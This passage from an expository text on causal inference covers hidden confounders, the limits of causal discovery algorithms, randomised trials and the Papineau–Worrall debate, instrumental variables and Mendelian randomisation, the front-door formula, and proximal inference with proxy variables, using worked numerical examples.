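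An algorithm that looks for tetrads found three traits in the schoolboys' answers, where standard factor analysis had found two. The three-trait model passed a statistical test that a model built from the factor analysis failed. However, the algorithm had first discarded nine of the 20 questions so that the rest would fit, which makes the comparison less impressive.

With assumptions about the form of the relationships, researchers can even work out how two variables are causally related from data on those two alone. In Papineau's example of the two dice, only the equation with the cause on the right had an independent error. Researchers can look for the same difference in data by fitting a straight line to predict each variable from the other. The errors from a fitted line are always uncorrelated with the predictor, but with the dice they are independent of it only when the predictor is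 the cause. If the two variables are totals that share one die, neither line gives independent errors, which shows that there is a hidden common cause.

The method fails when all the influences are normally distributed, since uncorrelated errors are then independent whichever variable is treated as the cause. It also needs the relationships to be linear or to belong to some other restricted class. An error that isn't independent may be due to a hidden cause or to the researcher fitting a straight line to a curved relationship.

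### How likely is it that nothing is hidden?

In 1999, the epidemiologist James Robins and the statistician Larry Wasserman objected to the whole approach in *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association Without Background Knowledge*. They argue that the guarantees for large samples depend on an unstated assumption that the probability that X and Y have no unmeasured common cause is not small compared with the size of the sample. In medicine and the social sciences, they say, there are so many possible common causes that at least one of them very likely affects both X and Y.

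How strongly a near-zero correlation suggests that X and Y are unconnected depends on how likely that was beforehand. Suppose that the correlation in a sample of 10,000 people is between −0.02 and 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. One explanation is that X and Y are unconnected. Another is that hidden common causes nearly cancel an effect of one on the other. If every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely under the second explanation, one this small would occur roughly 2 per cent of the time. Researchers who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should now be about 98 per cent sure that X and Y are unconnected. If they had initially given the first explanation one chance in a thousand, they should now give it only about 5 per cent.

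More data would eventually convince the second group too, since a sample of a million would raise their 5 per cent to about 32. Faithfulness therefore gives the right answer in the long run to anyone who starts with a fixed probability above zero. But Robins and Wasserman argue that the long run may require far more people than any study has. They conclude that observational studies can neither establish nor rule out small effects, and that even a large association needs knowledge of the subject to support a causal claim.

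### No sample size is safe

In 2003 Robins and Wasserman published a paper with Spirtes and Scheines, two of the people whose methods they had criticised. They distinguish two senses in which a procedure can be right in large samples. A procedure is pointwise consistent if, in each possible population, its probability of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if one sample size makes that probability small in all possible populations, apart from those where the effect is too small to matter. Researchers don't know which population their data come from, so they need uniform consistency to say in advance how large a sample is enough.

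They proved that, if there may be hidden common causes, procedures based on faithfulness can be pointwise consistent but never uniformly consistent. The smoking example illustrates the idea of the proof. Any useful procedure must sometimes report that X has no effect when X and Y are independent. For any sample size, however, there is a faithful population in which X has a large effect but the correlation is too close to zero to detect. The procedure will report no effect in that population almost as often as it does when X and Y are independent. Replacing −0.8 with −0.78 is enough to cause this error in a study of a few thousand people, and −0.799 would cause it in a study of a million.

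Robins and colleagues proved that, for linear relationships with normal distributions, measuring additional variables does not restore uniform consistency, whichever ones are chosen. For patterns like the sneezing one, uniform consistency fails if researchers don't know the time order, even when they know that there are no hidden causes. A randomised experiment does allow uniformly consistent tests. So does measuring every common cause, if the time order is known and these causes have only a few possible values.

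Carnegie Mellon University's *Causal Inference* lecture notes conclude that discovering causal graphs from observational data is "impossible", and that the only valid confidence interval for a confounded effect is the entire range of possible values. They also mock the inference from three variables in a known order, saying it would establish that "there are no confounding variables in the Universe". This exaggerates, since the inference concerns only causes shared by those variables, but people who use it do have to believe that a single independence observed in a finite sample can rule out every such cause.

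One response is to strengthen faithfulness. Zhang (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, considers versions that exclude near-cancellation as well as exact cancellation. Roughly, any dependence that the graph doesn't rule out must have at least a certain size. This restores uniform consistency but assumes much more about the world. For instance, it would exclude the population where sneezing closely tracks irritation, because the correlation of 0.011 is too small. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the $k$-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015) shows that a weaker condition is enough in some settings.

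The theorem concerns the worst case, and it is fair to reply that the misleading populations become rarer as the sample grows. Whether they are rare enough depends on the subject. The four authors list three possible responses, all of which they call controversial: measuring more confounders, calculating how strong a hidden cause would have to be, and continuing to search with weaker guarantees. The marsh grass study suggests that a search can sensibly be used to choose what to test in the greenhouse.

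### How well the algorithms do in practice

The theorems assume that independence tests are correct. Real tests make mistakes, and in FCI one mistake can cause others. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis explain in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) that a test that misses a real dependence removes a true link, and can also remove the information needed to put arrowheads on the links around it. Tests become weaker as researchers hold more variables fixed, so such mistakes are common in small samples.

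Researchers measure the errors of causal discovery algorithms by simulating data from graphs they have drawn themselves. In one set of simulations with hidden variables in *Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery* (2025), 92 per cent of the links that the FCI algorithm reported were real, and it found 71 per cent of the real ones. It did worse on direction, as about 70 per cent of its arrowheads were correct and it found only 46 per cent of the true ones. *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (2025) compared several algorithms on data with 0, 4 or 8 hidden common causes. Standard FCI was the fastest but the least accurate overall, and some of the others often returned graphs that do not correspond to any possible causal structure.

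Identifying which variables share a hidden cause is harder still. *LNML-based Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* (2026) reports a new method that scored between 0.73 and 0.77 for recovering directed causal relations, higher than FCI at all three sample sizes. But the method still had difficulty identifying the confounded pairs accurately.

Part of the difficulty is that FCI uses the double-headed arrow only for pairs in which neither variable causes the other. *FoundCause* (2026) describes tests that hide some variables and then check whether a method can identify which of the remaining pairs are confounded. In one of its three settings, one variable also caused the other in 493 of 1,039 confounded pairs. Even a perfect run of FCI would not give these pairs a double-headed arrow. Researchers most need a warning about such pairs, because the effect is real but its apparent size is wrong.

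Knowledge from outside the data can improve the results. In the simulations in *Cluster-Dags*, when a version of FCI was given groups of variables and the causal order of the groups, the share of its arrowheads that were correct rose from about 70 to 81 per cent. The share of true arrowheads that it found rose only from 46 to 50 per cent.

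## Randomisation and instruments: variation the hidden cause does not touch

Causal discovery algorithms make fewer mistakes when researchers supply part of the causal order. Researchers can do much better if they know what determines X, and the surest way to know is to assign X themselves by tossing a coin.

### Cutting the arrows into X

In the example population, the habit looks harmful because the trait U makes people take it up. Suppose researchers could toss a coin for each of the 1,000 residents and make the habit depend only on the result. On the graph, an arrow from the coin to the habit replaces the arrow from the trait. We would then expect 250 people in each of the four combinations of trait and habit. Among the 500 people with the habit, 125 with the trait and 25 without it would fall ill, and the same numbers would fall ill among the 500 without the habit. The illness rate would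 be 0.30 in both groups, which is correct because the habit has no effect on illness.

Assigning X by coin toss sets the factor P(X | U) − P(X | not-U) in the covariance identity to zero for every common cause at once, including those nobody has thought of. In *Metaphysics over Methodology*, Papineau describes this as "forcibly decorrelating" the other causes of Y from X, so that researchers can ignore them.

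This still relies on the common cause principle, but few people would doubt that a coin toss is unrelated to people's health.

Tossing a coin to assign treatment protects only against causes that were at work before the toss. Patients who know that they got the new drug may feel better because they expect to, so the toss can affect the outcome other than through the drug itself. Trials therefore use dummy pills and keep patients and doctors from knowing who got what. Randomising can also remove causal links that researchers may want to study. Weinberger (2014), in *Evidence-Based Policy*, points out that randomising an intermediate step breaks its link to the treatment, so the experiment can't show how much of the treatment's effect passes through that step.

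### Independence and balance

Randomisation makes X and U independent, which means people with the trait are exactly as likely to end up with the habit as people without it. The two groups in an actual trial can still contain different shares of people with the trait. If researchers randomly split 40 people, 20 of whom have the trait, into two equal groups, the shares will differ by 20 percentage points or more about a third of the time. The trait raises the risk of illness by 0.4, so a gap of 20 points shifts the comparison by 0.08. With 10,000 people, the gap exceeds 2 points only about 5 per cent of the time, and a gap of 2 points shifts the comparison by 0.008.

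Chance therefore causes errors in a randomised trial, but they shrink as the trial grows. In the observational study of the same population, more data only narrowed the error bars around the wrong value, 0.24.

Statisticians often assume independence and correct for imbalance in the same analysis. Xu, Nabi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Comprehensive Cohort Causal Effects in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, analyse a study that compared oral with topical ibuprofen for knee pain in older people. Some participants agreed to random assignment and others chose their own treatment. For the randomised participants, Xu and colleagues assume that treatment is independent of every measured characteristic, but they still adjust for those characteristics because chance can leave the treatment groups unequal in a finite sample.

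### Papineau and Worrall

Papineau argued in 1994 that randomisation gives a trial special force as evidence. According to Fuller (2018), in *The Confounding Question of Confounding Causes in Randomized Trials*, Papineau held that randomisation makes all other causes of the outcome independent of the treatment, and that this would show up in the long-run frequencies if researchers kept repeating the experiment. In *Metaphysics over Methodology*, Papineau separates two stages of research. Researchers first use ordinary statistics to infer the underlying probabilities from a sample, then infer causes from those probabilities. Randomisation helps with the second stage. If treated patients really have a higher probability of recovering, and nothing else that affects recovery is correlated with treatment, then the treatment causes recovery.

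In *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?*, the philosopher John Worrall (2002) objected that researchers run a trial once, not over the long run, and that the groups may differ in something important on that occasion. Even if any one factor is probably balanced, there are indefinitely many factors, so for all anyone knows there is a high probability that at least one is unbalanced. In Fuller's example, an outcome has 14 independent causes, each with a 95 per cent chance of being balanced, so the chance that all of them are balanced is only 49 per cent.

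Worrall (2007), in *Evidence in Medicine and Evidence-Based Medicine*, added that trial guides recommend checking the groups for imbalances in known factors and randomising again if there are any. This implies that randomisation doesn't reliably balance the known factors, and Worrall saw no reason to trust it to balance the unknown ones. He accepted as "cast-iron" the argument that doctors who choose which patients get a new drug may unintentionally keep the frailest off it, and that a random draw prevents this. But he thought the draw prevents it by keeping doctors from knowing who will get the drug, which can be done in other ways.

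The statistician Stephen Senn replied that this misunderstands what a trial needs, writing in *Randomization, ratios and rationality* (2012) that we are interested in only one variable, not indefinitely many. Larroulet Philippi (2022) makes a similar point in *There Is Cause to Randomize*. The observed difference between the groups is the effect of the treatment plus the net difference due to all the other causes, and imbalances in different causes often offset one another.

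The number of causes does not affect how much randomised groups are likely to differ by chance. Suppose that 30 per cent of people fall ill whichever group they are in. In a randomised trial with two groups of 5,000, the illness rates will differ by less than about 1.8 percentage points 95 per cent of the time, whether the illness has one cause or ten thousand. Researchers can work out this margin from how much the outcome varies within each group, without knowing any of its causes. In an observational study, they have no such margin for the bias from a hidden common cause.

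Fuller goes further and argues that balancing each cause is the wrong aim. In his example, a person has a blood marker if and only if two proteins are both present. Each protein occurs in half of the treated group and half of the untreated group, so each is balanced. But in the treated group the same half has both proteins, while in the untreated group nobody has both. Half of the treated people therefore have the marker and none of the untreated do, although the treatment has no effect.

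Worrall and Peter Urbach, whose work he built on, also doubted that tossing a coin is better than any other method nobody has reason to suspect, such as Urbach's suggestion of dividing patients by which side they part their hair on. Larroulet Philippi answers that a method can be suspect without the researcher knowing it. An American running a trial in India might assign people by letters in their surnames, unaware that surnames are related to caste. Suppes, in *Arguments for Randomizing* (1983), used the example of betting on balls drawn from an urn. He and most people would insist on mixing the balls thoroughly first, even with no particular reason to think someone had arranged them.

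In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Larroulet Philippi notes that most experimenters in development economics first group people by the factors they have measured and then randomise within the groups. This handles the known causes as Worrall recommends and leaves the rest to randomisation.

Worrall's best evidence is a case in which randomisation was hardly needed. More than 80 per cent of newborns with a certain lung condition used to die. Doctors in Michigan began treating such babies with a machine that supplies oxygen to the blood outside the body, and over several years fewer than 20 per cent of them died. The doctors expected their colleagues to dismiss this evidence, so they ran a randomised trial, published in 1985. All 11 babies who received the new treatment lived, and the one who received the old treatment died.

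It is hard to imagine a hidden common cause strong enough to produce the earlier difference. Richard Doll and Richard Peto, whom Worrall quotes, thought that selection bias could easily create a twofold difference in outcomes between equally good treatments, but could not plausibly create a tenfold one. They also pointed out that most important advances in treatment bring moderate improvements, and selection bias alone could easily produce differences of that size. For such treatments, Worrall's objections don't undermine Papineau's main point. A randomised trial can give the wrong answer by bad luck, but a study without randomisation can give it either by bad luck or because of a hidden common cause.

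### Vitamin A and lung cancer

The Norwegian study that Suppes cited in 1984 also found a large difference without randomisation. The rate of lung cancer was 0.53 per cent among the men who consumed little vitamin A and 0.09 per cent among the others. Suppes called low vitamin A intake a prima facie cause of lung cancer, but he thought the results too fragile to justify telling heavy smokers to eat lots of carrots.

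Two large trials later tested the idea with beta-carotene, which the body converts into vitamin A. In the ATBC trial, 29,133 male smokers in Finland took daily capsules for five to eight years, and a randomly chosen half got 20 milligrams of beta-carotene in theirs. The researchers reported in 1994 that 474 men in that half had developed lung cancer, 18 per cent more than the 402 in the other half. The American CARET trial gave beta-carotene with a form of vitamin A to half of 18,314 smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers. That half had 28 per cent more lung cancers and 17 per cent more deaths than the other half, and the investigators stopped the trial 21 months early.

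The old association also appeared in the Finnish data. Among men who got no beta-carotene from the researchers, those who had eaten more of it before the trial were less likely to develop lung cancer. So higher observed intake was associated with less cancer in the same population where assigning men a high intake led to more. A hidden common cause would explain the association, for example if men who eat a lot of vegetables also tend to smoke less heavily or live more healthily in other ways.

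The trials don't prove this explanation, because they tested a supplement rather than a diet. The Finnish dose was roughly ten times what the men got from food, and vegetables contain many other substances that might protect the lungs. The men were also at least 50 and had smoked for decades, so a good diet earlier in life might still have helped. But the trials show that giving smokers beta-carotene is a bad way to prevent lung cancer, which nobody could have learned from the Norwegian figures.

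A trial also shows only what happened to the people in it. Cartwright (2009), in *What are randomised controlled trials good for?*, holds that an ideal trial establishes that a treatment causes an outcome in the experiment, then asks where else it does so. The difference in outcomes between a trial's two groups is an average over the background contexts of the people in it. This average can be positive even if the difference is positive in only one context, and most people in another population may be in the other contexts. Worrall gives the example of benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug that did well in trials on people aged 18 to 65. Arthritis mainly affects older people, and the drug was withdrawn after many older patients died of liver and kidney failure.

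### Instruments

Researchers can hand out capsules, but they can't make people smoke or leave school. Sometimes, however, something that resembles a coin toss affects X without fully determining it. An instrument is a variable Z that meets three conditions:

1. Z influences X.
2. Z and Y share no hidden common cause.
3. Z affects Y only through X.

Suppose that in the example population the habit now adds 0.1 to everyone's risk of illness. A coin toss also decides which half of the residents get a leaflet promoting the habit. The probabilities are

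P(X) = 0.05 + 0.3 if Z + 0.6 if U

P(Y) = 0.1 + 0.1 if X + 0.4 if U,

where Z is getting the leaflet and U is the trait, which half of the residents have. As before, 80 per cent of people with the habit have the trait, against 20 per cent of everyone else. The illness rate is therefore 0.52 with the habit and 0.18 without it. The difference of 0.34 is more than three times the true effect.

A researcher who has never heard of the trait can compare people by leaflet instead:

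| | Have the habit | Fall ill |
|---|---|---|
| Leaflet | 0.65 | 0.365 |
| No leaflet | 0.35 | 0.335 |
| Difference | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The leaflet raised the rate of the habit by 0.30 and the rate of illness by 0.03. If the leaflet caused illness only through the habit, then the effect of the habit is 0.03 / 0.30 = 0.10, which is correct.

The same reasoning works for quantities. Suppose again that Y = βX + γU + noise, where the noise is unrelated to Z. Then

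Cov(Z, Y) = β Cov(Z, X) + γ Cov(Z, U).

The last term is zero because Z is independent of U, so β = Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, X), and the researcher can find β without measuring U or knowing how strongly it acts. The ratio uses only the variation in X that comes from Z, whereas fitting Y to X also uses the variation that comes from U.

Instruments also help with randomised trials in which some patients don't take their pills. The assignment then no longer determines who takes the drug, and whatever makes patients skip their pills may also affect their health. But the assignment is still random, so it can serve as an instrument for taking the drug.

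### Whose effect the ratio measures

In the leaflet example the habit affects everyone equally, but real effects differ between people. In 1994 the economists Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist worked out what the ratio then measures. Without a leaflet, 35 per cent of residents have the habit, and with one, 65 per cent do. If the leaflet never discourages anyone from the habit, 35 per cent would take it up anyway, 35 per cent never would, and 30 per cent, called compliers, would do so only if they got a leaflet. The leaflet changes nothing for the other 70 per cent, so the whole 0.03 difference in illness comes from the compliers, and the ratio, 0.10, is the habit's average effect on them. The habit might be harmless or far more dangerous for everyone else.

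Nobody can list the compliers, because we see what each person does either with a leaflet or without one, but not both. Two valid instruments for the same habit may have different compliers and so give different answers. Researchers need further assumptions to estimate the average effect on the whole population. Without them, they can only put upper and lower bounds on it.

If the leaflet puts some people off, the ratio may not equal the habit's effect on anyone. Suppose it persuades 35 per cent of the residents and puts off 5 per cent, so that the net change is still 0.30. Suppose also that the habit adds 0.1 to the risk of the first group and 0.7 to the risk of the second. The leaflet then changes the illness rate by 0.35 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 0.7 = 0, so the ratio is 0 even though the habit harms people in both groups.

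In 1991 Angrist and Alan Krueger used quarter of birth as an instrument to estimate the effect of schooling on pay. American children born early in the year start school at an older age, so they have completed less schooling when they reach the legal leaving age. Among men born in the 1930s, those born in the first quarter had on average 0.109 fewer years of schooling than the rest and earned about 1.1 per cent less, which implies that a year of schooling raises pay by about 10 per cent. The compliers here are men who left school as soon as the law allowed, so this estimate is weak evidence on whether university pays.

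### Weak instruments

An instrument is weak if it has little influence on X. The ratio then has a small denominator, which magnifies every error in the numerator. With 10,000 residents, the 95 per cent error bars around the leaflet estimate would run from about 0.04 to 0.16. If the leaflet raised the rate of the habit by only 0.02, the error bars would run from about −0.8 to 1.0.

The error from a small violation of the assumptions grows in the same way, and more data doesn't reduce it. Suppose the leaflet also causes stress, which adds 0.02 to the risk of illness. With the original leaflet, the ratio rises from 0.10 to (0.03 + 0.02) / 0.30 ≈ 0.17. With the weak leaflet, it rises to (0.002 + 0.02) / 0.02 = 1.1, which is impossible for a difference between two probabilities. Quarter of birth has a similar problem. If men born in the first quarter earned even 0.5 per cent less for reasons unrelated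 to schooling, the estimated return to a year of school would fall from 10 per cent to about 6.

Using many weak instruments together creates a further bias. In any sample, each instrument is slightly correlated with the hidden causes by chance, which pulls the estimate towards the confounded comparison that researchers wanted to avoid. In 1995 John Bound, David Jaeger and Regina Baker showed this by assigning random quarters of birth to the men in the schooling data. These random quarters couldn't affect anyone's schooling, yet the analysis that combined many instruments still produced plausible estimates with reassuringly small error bars.

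### Genes as instruments

In medicine, researchers now use instruments mostly in Mendelian randomisation, where Z is a genetic variant. Each parent has two copies of most genes and passes on one of them, more or less at random. Inheriting a variant that raises cholesterol is therefore like being assigned to higher cholesterol for life in a randomised trial, and a person's later diet or income can't change which variant they inherited.

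The method's best-known success concerns HDL, often called "good" cholesterol. People with more HDL have fewer heart attacks, and drug companies spent years developing ways to raise it. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied a genetic variant that raises HDL and has little effect on other blood fats. If the observed association were causal, carriers should have had about 13 per cent fewer heart attacks. In data on about 21,000 people who had had heart attacks and 95,000 who had not, carriers and non-carriers had almost the same risk. The same method showed that LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, causes heart attacks, as trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs had already shown. In a trial also published in 2012, the drug dalcetrapib raised HDL by roughly a third without preventing heart attacks, which is consistent with the genetic result.

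Mendelian randomisation can fail in several ways. Many variants affect more than one trait. For example, most variants that raise HDL also change other blood fats, which breaks the third condition. Neighbouring genes tend to be inherited together, so a variant may be correlated with another that affects the disease directly. Most variants also have small effects, which makes them weak instruments.

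The second condition can fail because ancestry influences both genes and circumstances. In 2005 Catarina Campbell and colleagues found that a variant that lets adults digest milk was strongly associated with height among Americans of European descent. The variant is more common in northern Europe, where people are also taller, and most of the association disappeared when they compared people whose grandparents came from the same region. Parents can create a similar problem, because the genes they pass on may also have shaped the child's home.

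Inheritance is random only given the parents' genes, so the fairest comparison is between siblings. In 2020, Ben Brumpton and colleagues made this comparison using data on about 61,000 siblings. The genetic evidence from unrelated people had suggested that being taller and having a lower body mass index lead to more education, but these effects largely disappeared among siblings.

### The assumption about Z

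Using an instrument Z replaces the assumption that X and Y have no hidden common cause with two others, that Z and Y have none and that Z affects Y only through X. If a researcher sets Z by tossing a coin, the first of these holds by design. Otherwise it needs an argument, which may be wrong. Larroulet Philippi recounts that many reputable economists accepted quarter of birth as an instrument until 2013, when Kasey Buckles and Daniel Hungerman showed that it is related to other influences on wages. Winter babies in the United States are more likely to have teenage or unmarried mothers.

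The instrumental inequality can expose some false instruments, but others may pass the test. Researchers can also look for groups in which the instrument should do nothing. In China, for example, a common genetic variant makes drinking unpleasant, so men who carry it drink less and have fewer strokes. Chinese women rarely drink, and among them the variant makes no difference to strokes. If it affected strokes by some route other than alcohol, it would probably do so in women too. This is good evidence for that variant, but not for any other. Voight and colleagues also combined 14 variants that raise HDL into a single score, so the assumption had to hold for each of the 14, unless their errors happened to cancel.

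## Mediators, proxies and repeated measurements: working around a cause that stays hidden

An instrument comes before X and is unrelated to the hidden cause. Researchers who can't find one can still work out the effect of X on Y, under certain conditions, if they have measured a variable that lies between the two.

### The front-door formula

Suppose that in the example population the habit now does cause the illness, but only by leaving a deposit in the lungs, M. Of the people with the habit, 90 per cent have the deposit, against 10 per cent of everyone else, whether or not they have the trait U. The risk of illness is

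P(Y) = 0.1 + 0.3 if M + 0.4 if U.

The illness rate is then 0.69 among people with the habit and 0.21 among the rest. The difference of 0.48 is twice the true effect, because people with the habit are four times as likely to have the trait. A researcher who has never heard of the trait can't hold it fixed.

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, proved that the researcher can find the effect anyway if M meets three conditions, which he called the front-door criterion:

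1. Every route by which X causes Y passes through M.
2. There is no open back-door path between X and M.
3. Holding X fixed blocks every back-door path between M and Y.

The derivation first finds the effect of X on M, then the effect of M on Y. The only indirect path between the habit and the deposit is habit ← trait → illness ← deposit. Illness is a collider on that path and blocks it, so the observed frequencies are also the effects:

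P(M | do(X = x)) = P(M | X = x).

The deposit and the illness do have an open back-door path, deposit ← habit ← trait → illness, but holding the habit fixed blocks it. By the adjustment formula,

P(Y | do(M = m)) = Σ P(Y | M = m & X = x′) × P(X = x′),

where the sum runs over both values x′ of the habit. The observed rates of illness are:

| | Deposit | No deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | 0.72 | 0.42 |
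| No habit | 0.48 | 0.18 |

Half the population has the habit, so the rate would be 0.60 if everyone had the deposit and 0.30 if nobody did. Since the habit acts only through the deposit, we can now join the two effects:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(M = m | X = x) × P(Y | do(M = m)).

If everyone had the habit, the illness rate would be 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.57. If nobody did, it would be 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.33. These are the true values, and the calculation uses no data on the trait. It needs people in all four cells of the table, so some people with the habit must lack the deposit and some without the habit must have it.

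### Why real cases are rare

In Pearl's illustration, X is smoking, M is tar in the lungs and Y is lung cancer. The hidden cause is a gene that makes people crave nicotine and also causes cancer. Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, lists objections to this example, most of them from the statistician David Freedman. The gene might also affect how much tar builds up, smoking might cause cancer by a route other than tar, and nobody can measure tar accurately in living people. Imbens adds that something else, such as a hazardous workplace, might cause both tar deposits and cancer.

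Such violations can cause large errors. If the habit also added 0.1 to the risk directly, its true effect would be 0.34, but the formula would still give 0.24 because it counts only the effect that passes through the deposit. If there were instead no direct effect, but the trait made the deposit more likely, the deposit might have a probability of 0.1, plus 0.6 for the habit and 0.2 for the trait. The habit's true effect would then be 0.18, and the formula would give about 0.29. This is closer than the raw difference of 0.46, but a researcher could not know how close.

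The statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth doubted in 1995 that researchers could often be confident that a hidden cause of X and Y has no effect on M. Pearl has since conceded that he would defer to cancer specialists about the smoking example, but he still expects the method to become a serious competitor to randomised trials. According to *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024), researchers have rarely applied the method, and hardly ever in the social sciences.

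A coin toss can guarantee that an instrument shares no hidden cause with Y, but Imbens points out that no design can guarantee this for a mediator. The most convincing application is therefore one in which something close to chance decides whether X leads to M. Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024), in *The Paper of How*, studied why Uber and Lyft riders who agree to share a car tip less than other riders. A rider who agrees may still travel alone, depending on who else happens to be going the same way. Bellemare and colleagues held fixed the full fare, the route and the two-hour period, and treated the remaining variation in whether these riders shared as chance. They found that almost all of the gap in tips came from the kind of person who agrees to share, and hardly any from agreeing itself, although many drivers blame the sharing. Because riders who decline never share, the estimate applies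 only to riders who agreed.

*Debiased Front-Door Learners for Heterogeneous Effects* (2025) applies the method to American states that enforce seat-belt use, with belt use as the mediator, and finds that these laws reduce deaths. The laws plausibly work only through belt use, but it is harder to believe that belt use and deaths share no hidden cause, since cautious drivers both wear belts and avoid crashes. The analysis relies on measured characteristics of each state to account for such causes.

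### Adjusting for an imperfect measurement

Researchers without a suitable mediator may have a rough measurement of the hidden cause itself, which they would naturally hold fixed. In the original example population, where the habit is harmless, suppose that 90 per cent of people with the trait have a mark on the skin, W, compared with 10 per cent of people without it. The mark is a proxy that correctly indicates whether someone has the trait in nine cases out of ten.

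Among people with the mark, 49 per cent of those with the habit fall ill, against 38 per cent of those without it. Among people without the mark, the figures are 22 and 11 per cent. Adjusting for the mark therefore leaves a difference of 0.11, less than half the raw difference of 0.24, though the habit's true effect is 0. The difference remains because the mark is sometimes wrong, and more often in one group than in the other. Among people with the mark, 97 per cent of those with the habit have the trait, against 69 per cent of those without the habit. Given a second mark, Z, that is equally reliable and independent of the first given the trait, adjusting for both still leaves a difference of about 0.06.

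Statisticians call this leftover error residual confounding. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, report that adjusting for a two-valued proxy like this one generally reduces the error, but can fail to when the hidden cause has more than two values. They also found a way to remove the error completely by using two proxies.

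### The bridge function

Miao and colleagues don't try to work out who has the trait. They look for a function of W that has the same average as the illness at each value of the trait. For the example population this function is

h(W) = 0.05 + 0.5 W,

where W is 1 for people with the mark and 0 for everyone else. Among people with the trait, 90 per cent have the mark, so h averages 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5, which is their risk of illness. Among people without the trait it averages 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, which is theirs. The function h is called a bridge function, and the general approach is known as proximal inference.

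A researcher who can't see the trait can't check these averages directly, but the second mark makes this unnecessary. Among people with the same habit status, Z is related to the illness and to W only through the trait. So if we compare those with and without Z, the illness rate and the frequency of W differ only because the share of people with the trait differs.

| Group | Fall ill | Have W |
|---|---|---|
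| Habit, Z | 0.489 | 0.878 |
| Habit, no Z | 0.223 | 0.346 |
| No habit, Z | 0.377 | 0.654 |
| No habit, no Z | 0.111 | 0.122 |

Among people with the habit, the illness rate is 0.266 higher with Z than without it, and the frequency of W is 0.532 higher. The slope of the bridge is the ratio of these differences, 0.5, and the intercept is 0.489 − 0.5 × 0.878 = 0.05. The same calculation for people without the habit gives the same slope and intercept.

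The last step is to average the bridge over the whole population. Half of all people have the first mark, so the rate would be 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30 whether everyone or nobody had the habit. Averaging over only the people with the habit, 74 per cent of whom have the mark, would give their raw rate of 0.42. If the habit added 0.1 to everyone's risk, the bridge for people with the habit would be 0.15 + 0.5 W, and the rate would be 0.40 if everyone had the habit and 0.30 if nobody did.

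The table also allows a simple test of whether the habit has any effect. All four groups lie on one line, on which the illness rate is 0.05 plus half the frequency of W. So the illness rate changes only as the trait does, and the habit explains none of the difference between groups. Miao and colleagues turned this into a formal test, which can sometimes work when Z has too few values for researchers to calculate the size of the effect.

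*An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues, 2020) gives a version for numerical variables that needs only two linear regressions. The researcher predicts W from X and Z, then predicts Y from X and the predicted W. The coefficient of X in the second regression estimates the effect of X on Y. Standard instrumental-variable software can do this, with Z as the instrument for W. When the proxies take many values and the researcher doesn't assume linear relationships, finding the bridge means solving an integral equation, in which small errors in the data can produce large errors in the answer.

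A researcher can also start from the treatment and find weights that undo the trait's influence on who takes up the habit. In a town of 1,000, 370 people have both the habit and Z, and 181 of them fall ill. Another 130 have the habit but not Z, and 29 of them fall ill. Weighting the first group by 0.78 and the second by 5.47 gives 181 × 0.78 + 29 × 5.47 ≈ 300 cases, again a rate of 0.30. These weights are the second bridge, and the researcher uses W to find them, just as Z was used to find the bridge for the illness. *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* (2026) combines the two bridges. Such combinations can give the right answer even when only one of the bridges is correct.

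### What proximal inference assumes

Proximal inference replaces the assumption that nothing is hidden with four others:

1. Among people alike in U, those who received x and those who didn't are exchangeable.
2. Among people alike in X and U, Z carries no information about Y.
3. Among people alike in U, W carries no information about X or Z.
4. Z varies enough with U to reveal every difference in U that could matter.

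The first assumption is usually easy to satisfy, because U can include whatever common causes there are. The next two are that Z affects Y only through X, if at all, and that neither X nor Z affects W. *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (2025) notes that either proxy may be a cause of U rather than an effect of it.

The fourth assumption, completeness, is that for any fixed value of X, the only function of U whose average is zero at every value of Z is the zero function. If U, W and Z each take finitely many values, each proxy needs at least as many values as U.

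The method can fail when the hidden trait has more levels than the proxies. Suppose that the trait has three equally common levels, and that W and Z each have probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 at those levels. People at the middle level take up the habit with probability 0.8, against 0.2 for everyone else, and their risk of illness is 0.5, against 0.1. The habit itself is harmless. Among people with the habit, two-thirds are at the middle level whether or not they have Z, so the illness rate doesn't change with Z. The slope of the bridge is then zero, and the method returns the raw illness rates, 0.37 for people with the habit and 0.14 for people without it. Checking that the proxies are related wouldn't reveal the problem, because W and Z are clearly correlated among people with the same habit. Researchers also can't count the levels of a trait they haven't observed.

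Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues argue that it is still easier to reason about these assumptions than about exchangeability given the measured factors. Their example is the effect of antiretroviral drugs on patients with HIV. Doctors have often decided whom to treat by the CD4 count, a blood test that gives an imperfect snapshot of the immune system. The count doesn't itself make patients sicker, so it could serve as Z. A score on a test of memory and thinking could serve as W, since it reflects an impairment that may affect both treatment and the course of the disease. Sorting measurements like this seems more manageable than listing every common cause. But a CD4 count is presumably a much better measure of the immune system than of memory, so if both matter, these two measurements alone are unlikely to satisfy completeness.

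### Negative controls

Even without Z, the mark W would have given the researcher reason to suspect a hidden common cause. The habit can't cause the mark, yet 74 per cent of people with the habit have the mark, against 26 per cent of people without the habit. Something else must connect the two, and it may connect the habit with the illness too.

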